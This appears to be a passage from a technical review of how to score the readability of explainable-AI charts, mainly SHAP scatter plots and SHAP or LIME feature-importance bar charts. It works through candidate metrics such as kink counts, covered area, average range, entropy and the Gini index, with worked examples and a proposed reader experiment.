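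Joining the dots from left to right doesn't help. In the plot for x2 in the small model f = x1 + x1·x2, neighbouring dots have unrelated values of x1, so the line zigzags. In a random sequence, about two points in three are peaks or troughs, which makes roughly 665 kinks for 1,000 dots. With that many kinks, the formula predicts an effort of 10.7 on a scale that ends at 9. Doubling the number of dots would also double the kinks, even though the model is the same.

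A more sensible method is to average the dots first and count kinks on the average. Nohara and colleagues drew such a line for their stroke patients. But the count then depends on how much one smooths. The true average for x2 is a flat line at zero, and any finite sample wobbles around it. Suppose an analyst cuts the range of x2 into equal intervals and joins the mean heights of the dots:

| Smoothing | Expected kinks | Predicted effort |
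|---|---|---|
| True average, no sampling noise | 0 | 1.7 |
| 10 intervals | about 5 | 4.2 |
| 50 intervals | about 32 | 6.5 |

More data would not fix this, because the wobbles would get smaller but each would still count as a full bend. The analyst would have to ignore bends no larger than the sampling error and report the smoothing along with the score.

Even a perfect average does not show the spread. The bow-ties for x1 and x2 both have straight averages, so both get the lowest possible score of 1.7, the same as a feature the model never uses. Covered area and average range are meant to capture what this score misses.

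### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with SHAP scatter plots since Kruschel and colleagues' paper appeared in conference proceedings in January 2025. Two larger studies of charts suggest that a geometric score should be tested again before it is used on a different type of chart. *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* (Chu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 1,800 images from 349 people. The number of corners in an image predicted its perceived complexity across chart types, which gives some support to counting kinks. Other measures worked best on particular types, such as edge density for network diagrams. *Eye of the Beholder* (Ellemose and Elmqvist, 2025) had 318 people rate 640 charts and found no correlation between the ratings and standard measures of image complexity. The two studies used different images and partly different measures, so they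 don't directly contradict each other, but neither supports using one formula for all charts.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead proposes models with several curves per feature, each for a stated condition. For example, the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals has one curve for working days and another for days off. In a test, 25 people answered 54% of questions correctly with these curves and 34% with the heatmaps that usually show interactions. Participants saw the curves first and had a warm-up with them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

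An analyst could treat a SHAP scatter plot in the same way. If the analyst splits the dots for x2 by whether x1 is positive or negative, the two averages are straight lines that cross at zero, one rising and one falling. Neither line has a kink, but a reader can see at once that the effect of x2 depends on x1. The score would then have to include the number of curves too. In the 2026 paper's judgment, readers can use two curves at a glance but not eight. The 2024 experiment had only one curve in every plot, so it gives no estimate of how much effort a second one adds.

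## Covered area and range of SHAP values as readability scores

Kruschel and colleagues describe their two proposed scores for SHAP scatter plots, covered area and average range, in a single sentence. Anyone computing them has to decide what counts as covered, how wide an interval should be and what to divide by, and these choices can change the result severalfold.

### Definitions

The formulas below are constructions that fit the wording of the proposal, and others would fit it too. Covered area can mean at least three things:

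- Inked area is the share of the frame's pixels that at least one dot touches.
- Grid area is the share of cells that contain the centre of at least one dot, once the analyst has cut the frame into equal cells.
- Envelope area is the area between the highest and the lowest dots, as a share of the frame.

If u(x) and l(x) are the highest and lowest SHAP values at feature value x, and the frame has width W and height H, then

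envelope area = ∫ [u(x) − l(x)] dx / (W · H)

For the average range, the analyst cuts the feature's axis into K intervals of equal width and takes the highest minus the lowest SHAP value in each:

average range = (1/K) · Σ (highest φ − lowest φ in interval k)

The result is in the units of the model's output. Dividing it by H gives a relative average range between 0 and 1, which can be compared with the areas.

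*Learning-From-Disagreement* (2022) describes an earlier use of such a grid. Its display sorts feature values and SHAP values into a two-way grid and draws one bubble for each non-empty cell, so that dots no longer hide one another. Dividing the number of bubbles by the number of cells would give the grid area, but the display uses the grid only for drawing.

### The bow-tie measured

In the small model f = x1 + x1·x2, the dots for x1 fill a bow-tie between two lines with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5. The gap between the lines is |x1|, and integrating this gap from −1 to 1 gives an area of 1. The frame runs from −1 to 1 horizontally and from −1.5 to 1.5 vertically, so its area is 6. The envelope area, as a fraction of the frame, is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17.

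The gap is 0 in the middle and 1 at both ends, so the average range is 0.5. Dividing by the frame's height of 3 gives 1/6 again. The two scores agree because, when the intervals are narrow, each adds a vertical strip to the area, and the strip's height is the range. If dots fill the cloud completely, the inked area is also the same. The two scores agree only if the frame fits the data tightly. A blank margin of 5% of the data's range on every side lowers the envelope area to 0.138 and the relative average range to 0.152.

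The frame causes a bigger problem when an analyst compares features. The dots for x2 also have a gap of |x2| at each value, so x2 has the same average range as x1, 0.5. But the dots for x2 have no upward trend and reach only from −0.5 to 0.5. If the software fits the vertical axis to the dots, the frame for x2 has a height of 1 and the score is 1/2, three times the score for x1. The plot for x1 gets a lower, better score only because its trend stretches the axis. Drawing both features on the same vertical axis or reporting the average range in output units removes the difference.

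Suppose that x2 takes only the values −1 and 1, each half the time. The SHAP values follow the same formula, but no dots fall between the two outer lines, so the bow-tie becomes two crossing lines. The highest and lowest dots have not moved, so the envelope area and the relative average range are still 1/6. The inked area now depends only on how thick the lines are. On a grid of 200 by 200 cells, the two lines pass through about 1.2% of the cells, while a filled bow-tie occupies about 17%.

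Two crossing lines are probably much easier to read than a filled cloud, since a reader can see at once that there are two kinds of case. The lines also cover less area, as one would expect if covered area measured readability, while the average range is the same in both plots. But a reader who wants to know how much the effect of x1 can differ between cases needs the average range.

### Dot size and sample size

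The covered area depends heavily on dot size, which has nothing to do with the model. In a frame of 600 by 400 pixels, 1,000 dots 5 pixels across can cover at most 8% of the frame. If the dots are 10 pixels across, the limit is 33%. Overlaps reduce both figures, but an analyst could still improve a plot's score a great deal by shrinking the dots.

Some of that improvement may be real. *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (2022) notes that larger points make a plot look denser, which directly affects the clusters people see, and can hide the points underneath. Below a certain size, though, readers can no longer see the dots, and shrinking them further still reduces the inked area. *Towards Perceptual Optimization of the Visual Design of Scatterplots* (Micallef, Palmas and colleagues, 2017) explored using a cost function based on human vision to choose marker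 size, opacity and similar settings automatically. Scores for different models would be easier to compare if an analyst first used a rule like this to fix the dot size.

The grid area and the average range depend on the number of cases, though not on dot size. A plot with 1,000 dots can touch at most 1,000 cells, which is 2.5% of a 200 by 200 grid, however widely the dots spread. The average range has a similar bias because a small sample rarely includes the extremes. If SHAP values are spread evenly between two limits, n dots span on average (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the true range, which is about 82% for 10 dots and 98% for 100. With 20 intervals, 200 cases give an average of 10 dots per interval and 2,000 give 100, so explaining 200 cases instead of 2,000 lowers the same model's average range by about a sixth.

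An analyst could correct for this if the dots were always evenly spread. But when the spread is bell-shaped, the range grows without limit as dots are added, averaging 3.1 standard deviations for ten dots, 5.0 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000. The score would keep rising as the analyst explained more cases, even though the model had not changed.

It is also unclear whether more dots make a chart harder to read. *VisCodeBench* (2026) found no meaningful association between the number of data points in a chart and its readability score on a scale from 1 to 5. An agent built on GPT-5 drew the charts from written requests. Most of the scores were close to 5, which left little room for an association. The charts were also of many kinds, so the finding is weak evidence about SHAP scatter plots.

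### Outliers

A range depends on only two dots, so one bad case can change it. Suppose a data-entry error gives one person x2 = 16 and x1 = 0.5, while the background dataset is clean. This person's SHAP value for x1 is 0.5 × (1 + 8) = 4.5, three times the previous maximum. With 20 intervals, the average range rises from 0.60 to 0.78. But the frame must now reach from −1.5 to 4.5, which doubles its height to 6, so the relative average range falls from 0.20 to 0.13. The envelope area falls as well. By either relative score, the plot is now more readable, because the outlier stretches the frame and squeezes the other dots together.

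Replacing the highest and lowest values with percentiles avoids most of this. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles within an interval barely changes when one dot in a hundred is wrong. If the values are evenly spread, this gap is 90% of the full range for any sample size that puts at least a few dozen dots in each interval. With percentiles, the bow-tie's score would be 0.15.

Clark and colleagues draw something very similar on their plots of the Hubble camera's unwanted signal. Their band shows a 90% range of the SHAP values, averaged within a moving bell-shaped window whose standard deviation is 5% of the feature's range. The band's average height would be a version of the average range that doesn't change suddenly at the edges of intervals. An analyst would have to calculate it from the SHAP values instead of measuring it on the page, because the vertical axes are logarithmic except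 near zero, so a spread from 1 to 10 takes up as much height as one from 10 to 100.

Using percentiles also discards real effects that are rare. If a drug greatly raises the predicted risk for the 3% of patients who also take another drug, their dots lie above the 95th percentile. The score then leaves out these dots, which may be the ones a doctor most needs to notice.

### Slopes and waves mistaken for spread

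SHAP values may rise or fall across an interval even if all cases with the same feature value have the same SHAP value. The average range then includes this change. The table shows how much this matters for the bow-tie of x1 and for a feature with no interactions whose dots lie exactly on a line of slope 1. Its values are for an unlimited number of dots, so they have no sample-size bias.

| Number of intervals | Width of each | Average range, bow-tie | Average range, straight line |
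|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| True spread | | 0.50 | 0 |

With four intervals, a straight line's score equals the bow-tie's true score. Narrower intervals fix this, but each contains fewer dots, so the sample-size bias grows. With 1,000 cases spread over 100 intervals, each interval has about ten dots and the measured range is nearly a fifth too low.

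A better remedy is to subtract the average curve from the dots and measure the range of what is left. The straight line then scores exactly zero with any number of intervals, and the bow-tie scores 0.55 with 20 intervals. The band on the Hubble plots probably has the same weakness as a wide interval. The signal jumps as the Sun passes the horizon, and a window that straddles the jump contains dots from both levels, so the band would widen there even if the dots formed a clean step.

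A curve that oscillates quickly is an extreme case. Suppose a feature has no interactions and its SHAP values follow sin(20πx) for x from −1 to 1. The dots form a thin wave with 40 kinks, which scores 6.8 out of 9 for effort under the formula for curves. Its envelope area is zero because there is only one height at each value of x. Its relative average range, however, depends on the number of intervals. With 20 intervals, each holds one complete wave, so the score is 1, the worst possible. With thousands of intervals, it is close to 0. An analyst who subtracts the average curve also gets a score near zero, which is correct as a measure of spread but doesn't show why the plot is hard to read, so the analyst has to report the number of kinks as well.

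### An explanation of zeros

A plot can score well on readability even if it contains no information. If an explanation method gave every feature an attribution of zero for every prediction, the dots would lie on a flat line with no area, range or kinks. Real SHAP values can't all be zero unless every prediction equals the baseline, but one could not detect a faulty method from the scores alone.

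A more realistic danger is that an analyst could smooth the plots by replacing every SHAP value with the average for that value of the feature. The plot for x1 would become a straight line and the plot for x2 a flat one, and both would get perfect scores even though they no longer showed the interactions. Developers who tuned their explanations to lower the covered area would end up making this kind of change. A score for spread is safe to use only alongside a measure of how much of the model's behavior the plot still shows.

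### Is a wide cloud a fault?

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* contains a proof that bears directly on this. It starts from a formula for the SHAP value of a feature j when the software fills in absent features independently:

φⱼ = own effect of j + (effects of pairs)/2 + (effects of triples)/3 + …

The sum includes only the pairs and triples that contain feature j. Feature j's own effect is the same in all cases with the same value of j, so subtracting the average SHAP value for those cases removes it. The remainder comes from interactions. The paper squares the remainders and adds them up over a grid of feature values, which gives one number for the whole plot.

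For the small model, the remainder in the plot for x1 is x1·x2/2. Its square averages 1/36 over all cases, so a typical dot lies about 0.17 output units from the average line. This distance equals the bow-tie's covered area only by coincidence. It measures nearly the same thing as the average range, but is steadier because it uses all the dots instead of the two most extreme ones in each interval.

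If the SHAP values are exact and absent features were filled in independently, a wide cloud therefore means that the feature interacts with others. The cloud's width understates these interactions, because SHAP assigns each feature only half of a pair's effect and a third of a triple's. The single-case curves that Goldstein and colleagues proposed show each effect in full, so their spread for x1 is twice as wide as the bow-tie.

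This changes how the scores can be used. Researchers who study feature effects already measure this kind of spread, which they call heterogeneity, and treat it as a warning about the model's average curve, not as a sign of a bad drawing. *RHALE* (2023) defines it as how far the effects for single cases differ from the average effect, and criticizes the usual interaction statistics for giving one figure for a pair of features without showing where on the plot the interaction matters. The ranges of the separate intervals do show this, so publishing only their average would lose that information. *Effector* (2024), a Python package, reports a single heterogeneity score with its feature-effect plots. Its comparison of software, last checked in July 2026, found no other library that does so, including SHAP's.

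A SHAP plot can match the model and still be hard to read, and sometimes another plot shows the same interaction more clearly. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, which studied a wing section, found an interaction hard to read from a scattered SHAP plot. Plotting the two shape variables together showed that the model predicted the least drag when both were low, which makes the wing thinner.

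The cases can also be split into groups, using the size of the spread as a guide. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* describes an algorithm that tries many splits and keeps the one with the least spread within the groups. In one test, a feature's effect was strongly positive or strongly negative depending on whether another feature was above zero. The algorithm split the data very close to zero, and this single split removed 98% of the interaction-related spread in the single-case curves.

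Splitting the cases helps less with the small model because the effect of x1 changes gradually with x2. A split at x2 = 0 lowers the average range from 0.5 to 0.25. Splitting each half again lowers it to 0.125, but the reader then has four plots to study instead of one.

An analyst can test whether a plot looks crowded because of how it was drawn. The drawing was at fault if the plot becomes clear with smaller or more transparent dots, or with a random subset of the cases. If the cloud stays just as wide, the spread is in the SHAP values.

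### Hidden dots

For a fixed number of dots, covered area falls as overplotting (dots lying on top of one another) increases, so it is not a measure of overplotting. For example, 1,000 dots on a thin curve hide one another almost completely, yet the curve is easy to read. If the same dots spread out over the frame, they overlap less and cover more area.

*A Quality Metric to Improve Scatterplots for Explainable AI* (Liu, Ruddle and colleagues, University of Leeds, 2024) introduces a measure of overplotting and tests it on SHAP values. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less is hidden. The researchers used a tree model that classified people by income, and coloured the dots by whether the person was a husband or a wife. When they raised the marker size from 5 to 120, the dots for wives covered more of the dots for husbands, and the score fell from 0.76 to 0.41.

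Liu, Bogachev and colleagues (2025), in *OM4AnI*, published a fuller version. It gives each dot a weight that is larger the more unusual the dot's position is for its class, then works out which dots cover each pixel and in what order the software draws them. The score is

Q = T / (T + λ·S + β·D)

T is the total weight of the top dots across all pixels. S is the total weight of the hidden dots of the same class as the dot on top, and D is the total weight of those of a different class. In the tests, λ was 0 and β was 10, so only dots hidden by a dot of another class lowered the score. Suppose dots cover 100 pixels, ten of these pixels each hide one dot of another class, and all weights are 1. The score is then 100/(100 + 10 × 10) = 0.5. If β were 1, it would be 0.91, so scores are comparable only when the settings match.

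Liu and colleagues tested this version on 948 plots of well-separated clusters, most of them made by varying the dot size and drawing order. None of these plots showed SHAP values. As the number of hidden pixels increased, the new scores fell more steadily than those of six older measures. However, the test favored the new measure because it counted pixels hidden by dots of another class, which is almost what the new measure computes and not what the older ones were built for. Liu and colleagues didn't use human judgments because people can't report dots they can't see. That is a fair reason for this purpose, but the test therefore doesn't show whether readers do better with high-scoring plots.

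The measure would need changes before it could score most SHAP scatter plots. It requires classes and opaque dots, but a SHAP plot may use a single colour or a continuous colour scale, and its dots may be transparent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives unrealistically high scores to markers too small to see. Inked area has the same flaw.

### Scores computed from the whole image

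A more general approach is to treat the chart as a picture and measure its edges, corners or colours. Chu and colleagues showed people pairs of images and asked which was more complex, meaning more detailed or intricate. People took about four seconds per pair. Twelve image measures together accounted for 41% of the variation in the resulting complexity scores. Edge density, the share of pixels that lie on an edge, had the largest weight, followed by the number of distinct colours and the number of corners.

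Edge density would behave differently from inked area in a scatter plot. Each separate dot has its own outline, but when the dots grow and merge into a solid patch, most of the outlines disappear, so edge density falls while inked area keeps rising. The plot is then simpler by edge density but worse by inked area. The study by Chu and colleagues can't show which measure is closer to readability, because they deliberately left readability out and gave people nothing to look up in the charts.

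The results in *Eye of the Beholder* are more discouraging. The best of its four image measures had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's complexity ratings, explaining about 4% of the variation. The ratings also differed greatly by chart type, averaging 4.4 for line charts and 6.4 for scatter plots on a scale from 1 to 10. The effort formula for curves may therefore give dots too low a rating, even when they trace the same curve.

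*Eye of the Beholder* also had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rate the charts, and concludes that its ratings were similar to people's. But the paper's statistical test found a significant difference between the two sets of ratings, which is evidence that their averages differ. The test doesn't show whether the model ranked the charts in the same order as people did, which a readability score would need to do. A newer model may be a better judge, and might cost less than a panel of readers, but someone would still have to check its ratings against people's.

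### An experiment that would test the scores

Nobody seems to have tested either score on readers. A good test could follow the 2024 study of curves, but it should use plots made from formulas and have readers answer questions as well as rate their effort.

A suitable family of models is f = h(x1) + c·x1·x2. The function h sets the bends in the average curve, and c sets the strength of the interaction. If both features are independent and average zero, the exact SHAP value of x1 is h(x1) minus its mean, plus c·x1·x2/2, so the plots contain no estimation error. The experiment would vary five things:

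| What varies | Levels |
|---|---|
| Number of dots | 200 or 2,000 |
| Dot size | small or large |
| Bends in the average curve | 0, 2 or 6 |
| Strength of the interaction | none, weak or strong |
| Values of x2 | continuous, or only −1 and 1 |

Without an interaction, the values of x2 don't affect the plot, so there are 60 combinations instead of 72. All plots should have the same vertical axis and no real-world labels.

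For each plot, readers would answer four questions. What is the average height of the dots at a given feature value? How far apart are the highest and lowest dots there? Does the average rise or fall between two given values? Does the feature's effect depend on another feature? They would then rate their mental effort on the nine-point scale from the 2024 study. A smaller group could also fill in the layout scale of the PREVis questionnaire.

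Four fifths of the 60 plots contain an interaction, so a reader who always answered yes to the last question would be right 80% of the time. Showing the plots without an interaction more often, until they make up half of all trials, would lower this to 50%.

The experiment needs more people than the study of curves. Twelve ratings per plot were enough there because readers chose from nine levels, but a right-or-wrong answer carries less information. With 12 answers, the share of correct ones has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, and with 100 answers it is at most 5. If each person saw 15 plots, 100 answers per plot would take about 400 people, and somewhat more with the extra interaction-free trials. It would also be better to keep people who make mistakes on the graph-reading test and record their scores, since real audiences include such people.

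The plots in which x2 has only two values would best distinguish between the candidate scores, because they have the same average range as the matching filled clouds but far less inked area. If people read them much more accurately than the filled clouds, inked area is the better score, but if people read both equally badly, average range is better. The two dot sizes provide another check. Average range and envelope area don't change with dot size, so neither could explain a difference in accuracy between small and large dots.

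Whether a wide cloud of points makes a plot harder or easier to read may also depend on the question. It should make the average height harder to judge but make it easier to notice that the feature's effect depends on another feature. If results confirmed this, no single number could rank plots by readability, and a developer would have to choose a score for the question that readers need to answer.

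The analysis should fit each score to readers' errors on some of the plots and use it to predict their errors on the rest. It should also include simpler scores, such as the number of dots and the number of kinks, because a new score is worth having only if it predicts errors better than they do. A few smoothed plots, with every dot moved to the average curve, would be a useful control. Readers would probably find these plots the easiest to read but, whenever c is not zero, wrongly answer that the effect does not depend on another feature.

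If a score passed, the next step would be to try it on SHAP plots of real models. Most of the questions would still have exact answers, because the heights of the dots are known even when the model is too complex to understand.

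## Scores for bar charts and feature lists

A LIME chart, or a SHAP bar chart for one prediction, is a short list of features with a bar beside each. A score for these charts has to measure how long the list is and how unevenly the total is divided among the bars. Covered area and average range don't apply here because they describe a cloud of dots.

### Number, entropy, Gini index and words

The simplest score is the number of features shown. *Incremental XAI* (2024) notes that researchers often use it to measure mental load. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) explained predictions from supercomputer monitoring data, and one of its SHAP explanations listed 187 features. The count is less useful for comparing LIME with other methods, because LIME's user sets the number in advance and gets no guidance on how to choose it.

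A count also treats a bar that fills the chart like one that is barely visible. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, take size into account. They turn the attributions φ of the d features into shares of the total, ignoring signs, and compute the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

entropy = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if one feature accounts for the whole total and ln d if all d features have equal shares, so a lower value means a simpler list. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret.

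The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, runs the other way, so a higher value means a more concentrated list. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to attributions. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, the formula in *H-Sets* (2026) becomes

Gini index = 1 − 2 · Σ p₍ₖ₎ · (d − k + 0.5) / d

Suppose three features have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90, and e to the power 0.90 is about 2.5. The Gini index is 1 − 2 × (0.1 × 0.833 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.167) = 0.33.

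| Shares | Entropy | Equally important features | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| three equal shares | 1.10 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

*H-Sets* gives the Gini index of a list in which only one feature counts as 1, but its formula gives 1 − 1/d, which is 0.67 for three features and 0.90 for ten. The index therefore depends on features that the reader may never see. If the model in the first row had seven more features with attributions of zero, its Gini index would rise from 0.33 to 0.80, although the visible bars and the entropy would stay the same.

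The length of a verbal version is the number of words needed to write the list out as sentences. It is comparable between explanations only if they use the same template. The template in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the prediction, then the features that support it in order of importance, and then those that count against it. For a numerical feature, it also gives whether the value is above or below average. One example, about a telecoms customer predicted to leave, uses 48 words for five features. Each feature adds a clause, so the length depends mostly on the number of features and partly on how long their names are. The sentences give the order of the features but not the sizes of their attributions.

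### What the scores leave out

None of these scores depends on whether readers understand the features. Rossberg and colleagues tested this by training two models on the same data. One used the five most important features. The other used the five that people had rated easiest to understand among the eight or nine most important. To predict whether a patient smokes, the second model used age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine.

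The two models were about equally accurate. When 60 people saw explanations from both models side by side, they chose the one with clearer features as easier to understand about 65% of the time for the telecoms data and 72% for the medical data. Both versions had five features, so counting features could not have predicted this preference. The evidence is limited, though, because people reported their own understanding and were not tested on it, and ratings from a separate group who saw each explanation on its own did not differ significantly. It can also be hard to guess which feature names people will find unclear. People rated "hearing (right)" as relatively difficult, perhaps because of its units.

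When LIME bins a feature, a bar labelled "28 < age <= 37" counts as one feature, just like a bar labelled "age". But the reader has to decode the inequality and know that the bar compares people in that age range with everyone else. The chart also doesn't show whether the prediction would change at 38.

Conditions can make a model easier to read as well as harder. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) rewrote an equation for loan default in three simpler forms: a rule with only "high" or "low" for each feature, a scorecard with points for each condition met, and a plain count of conditions met. Their 36 respondents found all three easier than the equation. Counting features would miss this difference, because all four versions use the same seven. The conditions also discarded information. On a measure of how well a model picks out the rare defaults, with a maximum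 of 1, the equation scored 0.885 and the scorecard 0.329.

Entropy and the Gini index ignore signs too. Attributions of +0.5 and +0.5 have the same entropy, 0.69, as attributions of +0.5 and −0.5. In a SHAP chart, the first pair raises the prediction by 1 and the second leaves it at the baseline. Opposing bars can be harder to read. One participant in the study by Abdul and colleagues found negative values confusing because "increasing" meant becoming more negative.

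Entropy also barely distinguishes a tie for first place from a clear leader. Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, and shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 have 0.95, though only the first list has a single most important feature. In the second, the software still has to put one of the tied features on top, and readers may take the order seriously. In a LIME chart, that order may change from one run to the next.

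### Cutting the list

Suppose a model's house price predictions average 200,000, and it predicts 238,000 for one house. The SHAP values of its eight features, in thousands, are +30, +15, −12, +8, −6, +5, −3 and +1. A developer who wants a simpler chart can show only the three longest bars.

| Chart | Bars | Entropy | Equally important features | Sum of bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 8 | 1.74 | 5.7 | +38 |
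| Top three | 3 | 1.02 | 2.8 | +33 |
| Top three and one remainder bar | 4 | 1.22 | 3.4 | +38 |
| Top three and two remainder bars | 5 | 1.52 | 4.6 | +38 |

Shortening the list halves the effective number of features without making the model simpler. Removing the smallest bar always lowers the entropy, so a developer can keep improving this score by removing bars until only one is left and the entropy is zero. In this example, a reader of the short chart would get a price of 233,000 instead of 238,000.

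A remainder bar, which adds up the values of all the features left out, corrects the total. The SHAP library's waterfall plot includes one by default when there are too many features to show. In this example the remainder is only +5, the sum of +14 and −9, but the hidden features account for 23 of the 80 units of movement in the full chart, nearly twice as much as the third bar. If they had cancelled out exactly, the remainder bar would have had no length. Two remainder bars, one for the positive values and one for the negative, show both amounts but add a bar to the chart.

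LIME has no equally simple fix, because its bars don't generally add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and features it did not select have no coefficients.

The Gini index can rise or fall when the list gets shorter. In the example, it is 0.45 for all eight features. With only the top three shown, it falls to 0.21 if the five hidden features are left out of the calculation, but rises to 0.70 if they are counted as zeros. Published values therefore mean little unless they are reported with the treatment of hidden features. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, normalises the entropy to compare cases with different numbers of features. Dividing by the maximum, ln d for d features, gives 0.84 for the full chart and 0.93 for the top three, so the shorter chart scores worse after normalisation.

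*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) avoids the problem by comparing only lists of equal length. Another solution is to compute the entropy from all the attributions before shortening the list, and to report the number of bars separately, so that a developer can't improve the entropy score by hiding features.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes effective complexity, a score that can help decide where to cut off a feature list. It is the smallest number of important features one must keep for the expected loss in the model's performance to stay within a set tolerance. Calculating it requires running the model, so it doesn't measure readability alone.

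A list that passes such a test may still differ from the full model. When Lumadjeng and colleagues cut their loan equation from 42 features to about seven, its score for finding defaults fell only from 0.886 to 0.885. But the rank correlation between the full and shortened equations was 0.85, so the two ordered about 8% of applicant pairs differently. On their other three datasets, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.85.

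### Length and effort

Longer lists take longer to read. Abdul and colleagues measured reading time for explanations with 4, 8 or 12 features, some of them drawn as thin bars with a dot at the end. Each extra bar raised the logarithm of the reading time by about 0.048. If this is the natural logarithm, each bar added about 5%, and a chart with 12 bars would take nearly 50% longer to read than one with four. The participants were memorising the charts, so the effect on ordinary reading may differ.

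The effect of length on accuracy is less clear. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) used lists of if-then rules and found that extra lines slowed people down but had little effect on accuracy. In a similar experiment, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that new concepts slowed people more than extra length did, which fits the results on unclear feature names.

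*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) asked people to judge which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in an image. The median times were 17.4, 27.5 and 46.2 seconds. People spent less time per concept in the longer lists (1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, compared with 2.2 with 8) and recognised concepts less accurately. Even so, predictions of the model's output based on their answers were right 63% to 65% of the time at every list length.

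Length seems to matter more when readers have to calculate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) compared linear models that used two or eight features to predict apartment prices. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that people estimated the model's output better with two features and visible weights. The 2020 paper objects that this doesn't carry over to complex models, because the task was simple multiplication. That objection is fair, but the result is still relevant to adding up the bars of a SHAP chart, which is also arithmetic.

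People also tend to prefer short explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people compared justifications of a scheduling decision. They preferred two reasons to three, and two to four even more strongly. But *Incremental XAI* warns that oversimplified explanations reduce trust.

Word count is an incomplete measure for verbal versions. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) had people judge whether a system had answered a question correctly. Longer explanations helped more than shorter ones when people read them on a screen, but less when people heard them. Condensing the text did not help listeners, and people rated a condensed summary as too long more often than an extract of the same length, perhaps because the summary contained more information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think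 They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

There is much less evidence about concentration. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of image explanations from 24 people and found no significant correlation between the ratings and the Gini index. An image has thousands of pixels, so this result may not apply to a chart with five bars. A low entropy or a high Gini index does not show that an explanation is good, since Selbæk and Hammer found that both scores can favour a deliberately damaged explanation. A direct test would keep the number of bars fixed, vary only their shares, and measure how quickly and accurately people read them.

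### SHAP, LIME and Anchors compared

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP, LIME and Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule. The paper's system turns each explanation into text for a chosen type of reader. The table shows the average effective complexity, the number of tokens (pieces of text that a language model processes) for a non-technical reader, and the satisfaction rating out of 5.

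| Measure | Dataset | SHAP | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features needed | heart disease (13 features) | 8.6 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Features needed | thyroid cancer (16 features) | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Tokens | heart disease | 2,110 | 2,029 | 2,314 |
| Tokens | thyroid cancer | 3,607 | 3,782 | 3,398 |
| Rating | heart disease | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Rating | thyroid cancer | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

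A language model filled in the satisfaction questionnaire for each type of reader, and Corrales and colleagues leave tests with human participants to future work. SHAP's higher ratings therefore don't show that people prefer longer lists.

The token counts include the input to the language model, which the reader doesn't see, so they don't measure reading length, although Corrales and colleagues describe them as what a reader has to process. Anchors needed the fewest features on both datasets but used the most tokens on the heart data. The number of features varied widely between cases, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8.

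The closest comparison involving human readers is *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which tested lists of weights, as in LIME, against decision rules on 340 people. The explanations covered whole models instead of single predictions, and every model had six features. Weights helped people most with a model of wine quality, whose effects were roughly linear, while rules helped most with a less linear model of whether mushrooms are edible.

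## Why the picture can differ from the model

A SHAP plot can be easy to read and correctly computed but still mislead readers about the model. The Shapley rule divides the effect of an interaction among the features involved, a feature may get credit because it is correlated with another, and a large model has far more effects than one number per feature can show.

### Using a plot to predict a change

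In the small model f = x1 + x1·x2, the output for a case with x2 = −0.8 is 0.2·x1. If x1 rose from −0.5 to 0.5, the output would rise from −0.1 to 0.1, but the plots suggest a much larger effect.

| Source of the answer | Rise for one unit of x1 |
|---|---|
| The model at x2 = −0.8 | 0.2 |
| SHAP dots at x2 = −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average curve through all the dots | 1.0 |

These dots all show correct SHAP values. The missing 0.4 is in the plot for x2, where the case's dot falls from 0.2 to −0.2 even though x2 has not changed. A reader has to add the changes in both plots, 0.6 and −0.4, to get the right answer of 0.2.

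A stronger interaction can make the dots in the SHAP plot slope in the opposite direction from the model's output. If the model is f = x1 + 1.5·x1·x2, then at x2 = −0.8 each unit increase in x1 lowers the output by 0.2 but raises the dots by 0.4.

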